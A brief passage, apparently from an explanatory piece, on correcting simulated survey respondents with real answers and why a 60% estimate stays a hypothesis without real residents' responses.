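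The real answers remove the model's average error, however large it is. The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track differences between individuals, which simulated samples often understate. Without any answers from real residents, the correction can't be calculated, and the 60% remains a hypothesis. Market researchers and pollsters often want simulated respondents for hard-to-reach groups, from whom even 400 real answers may be difficult to get.
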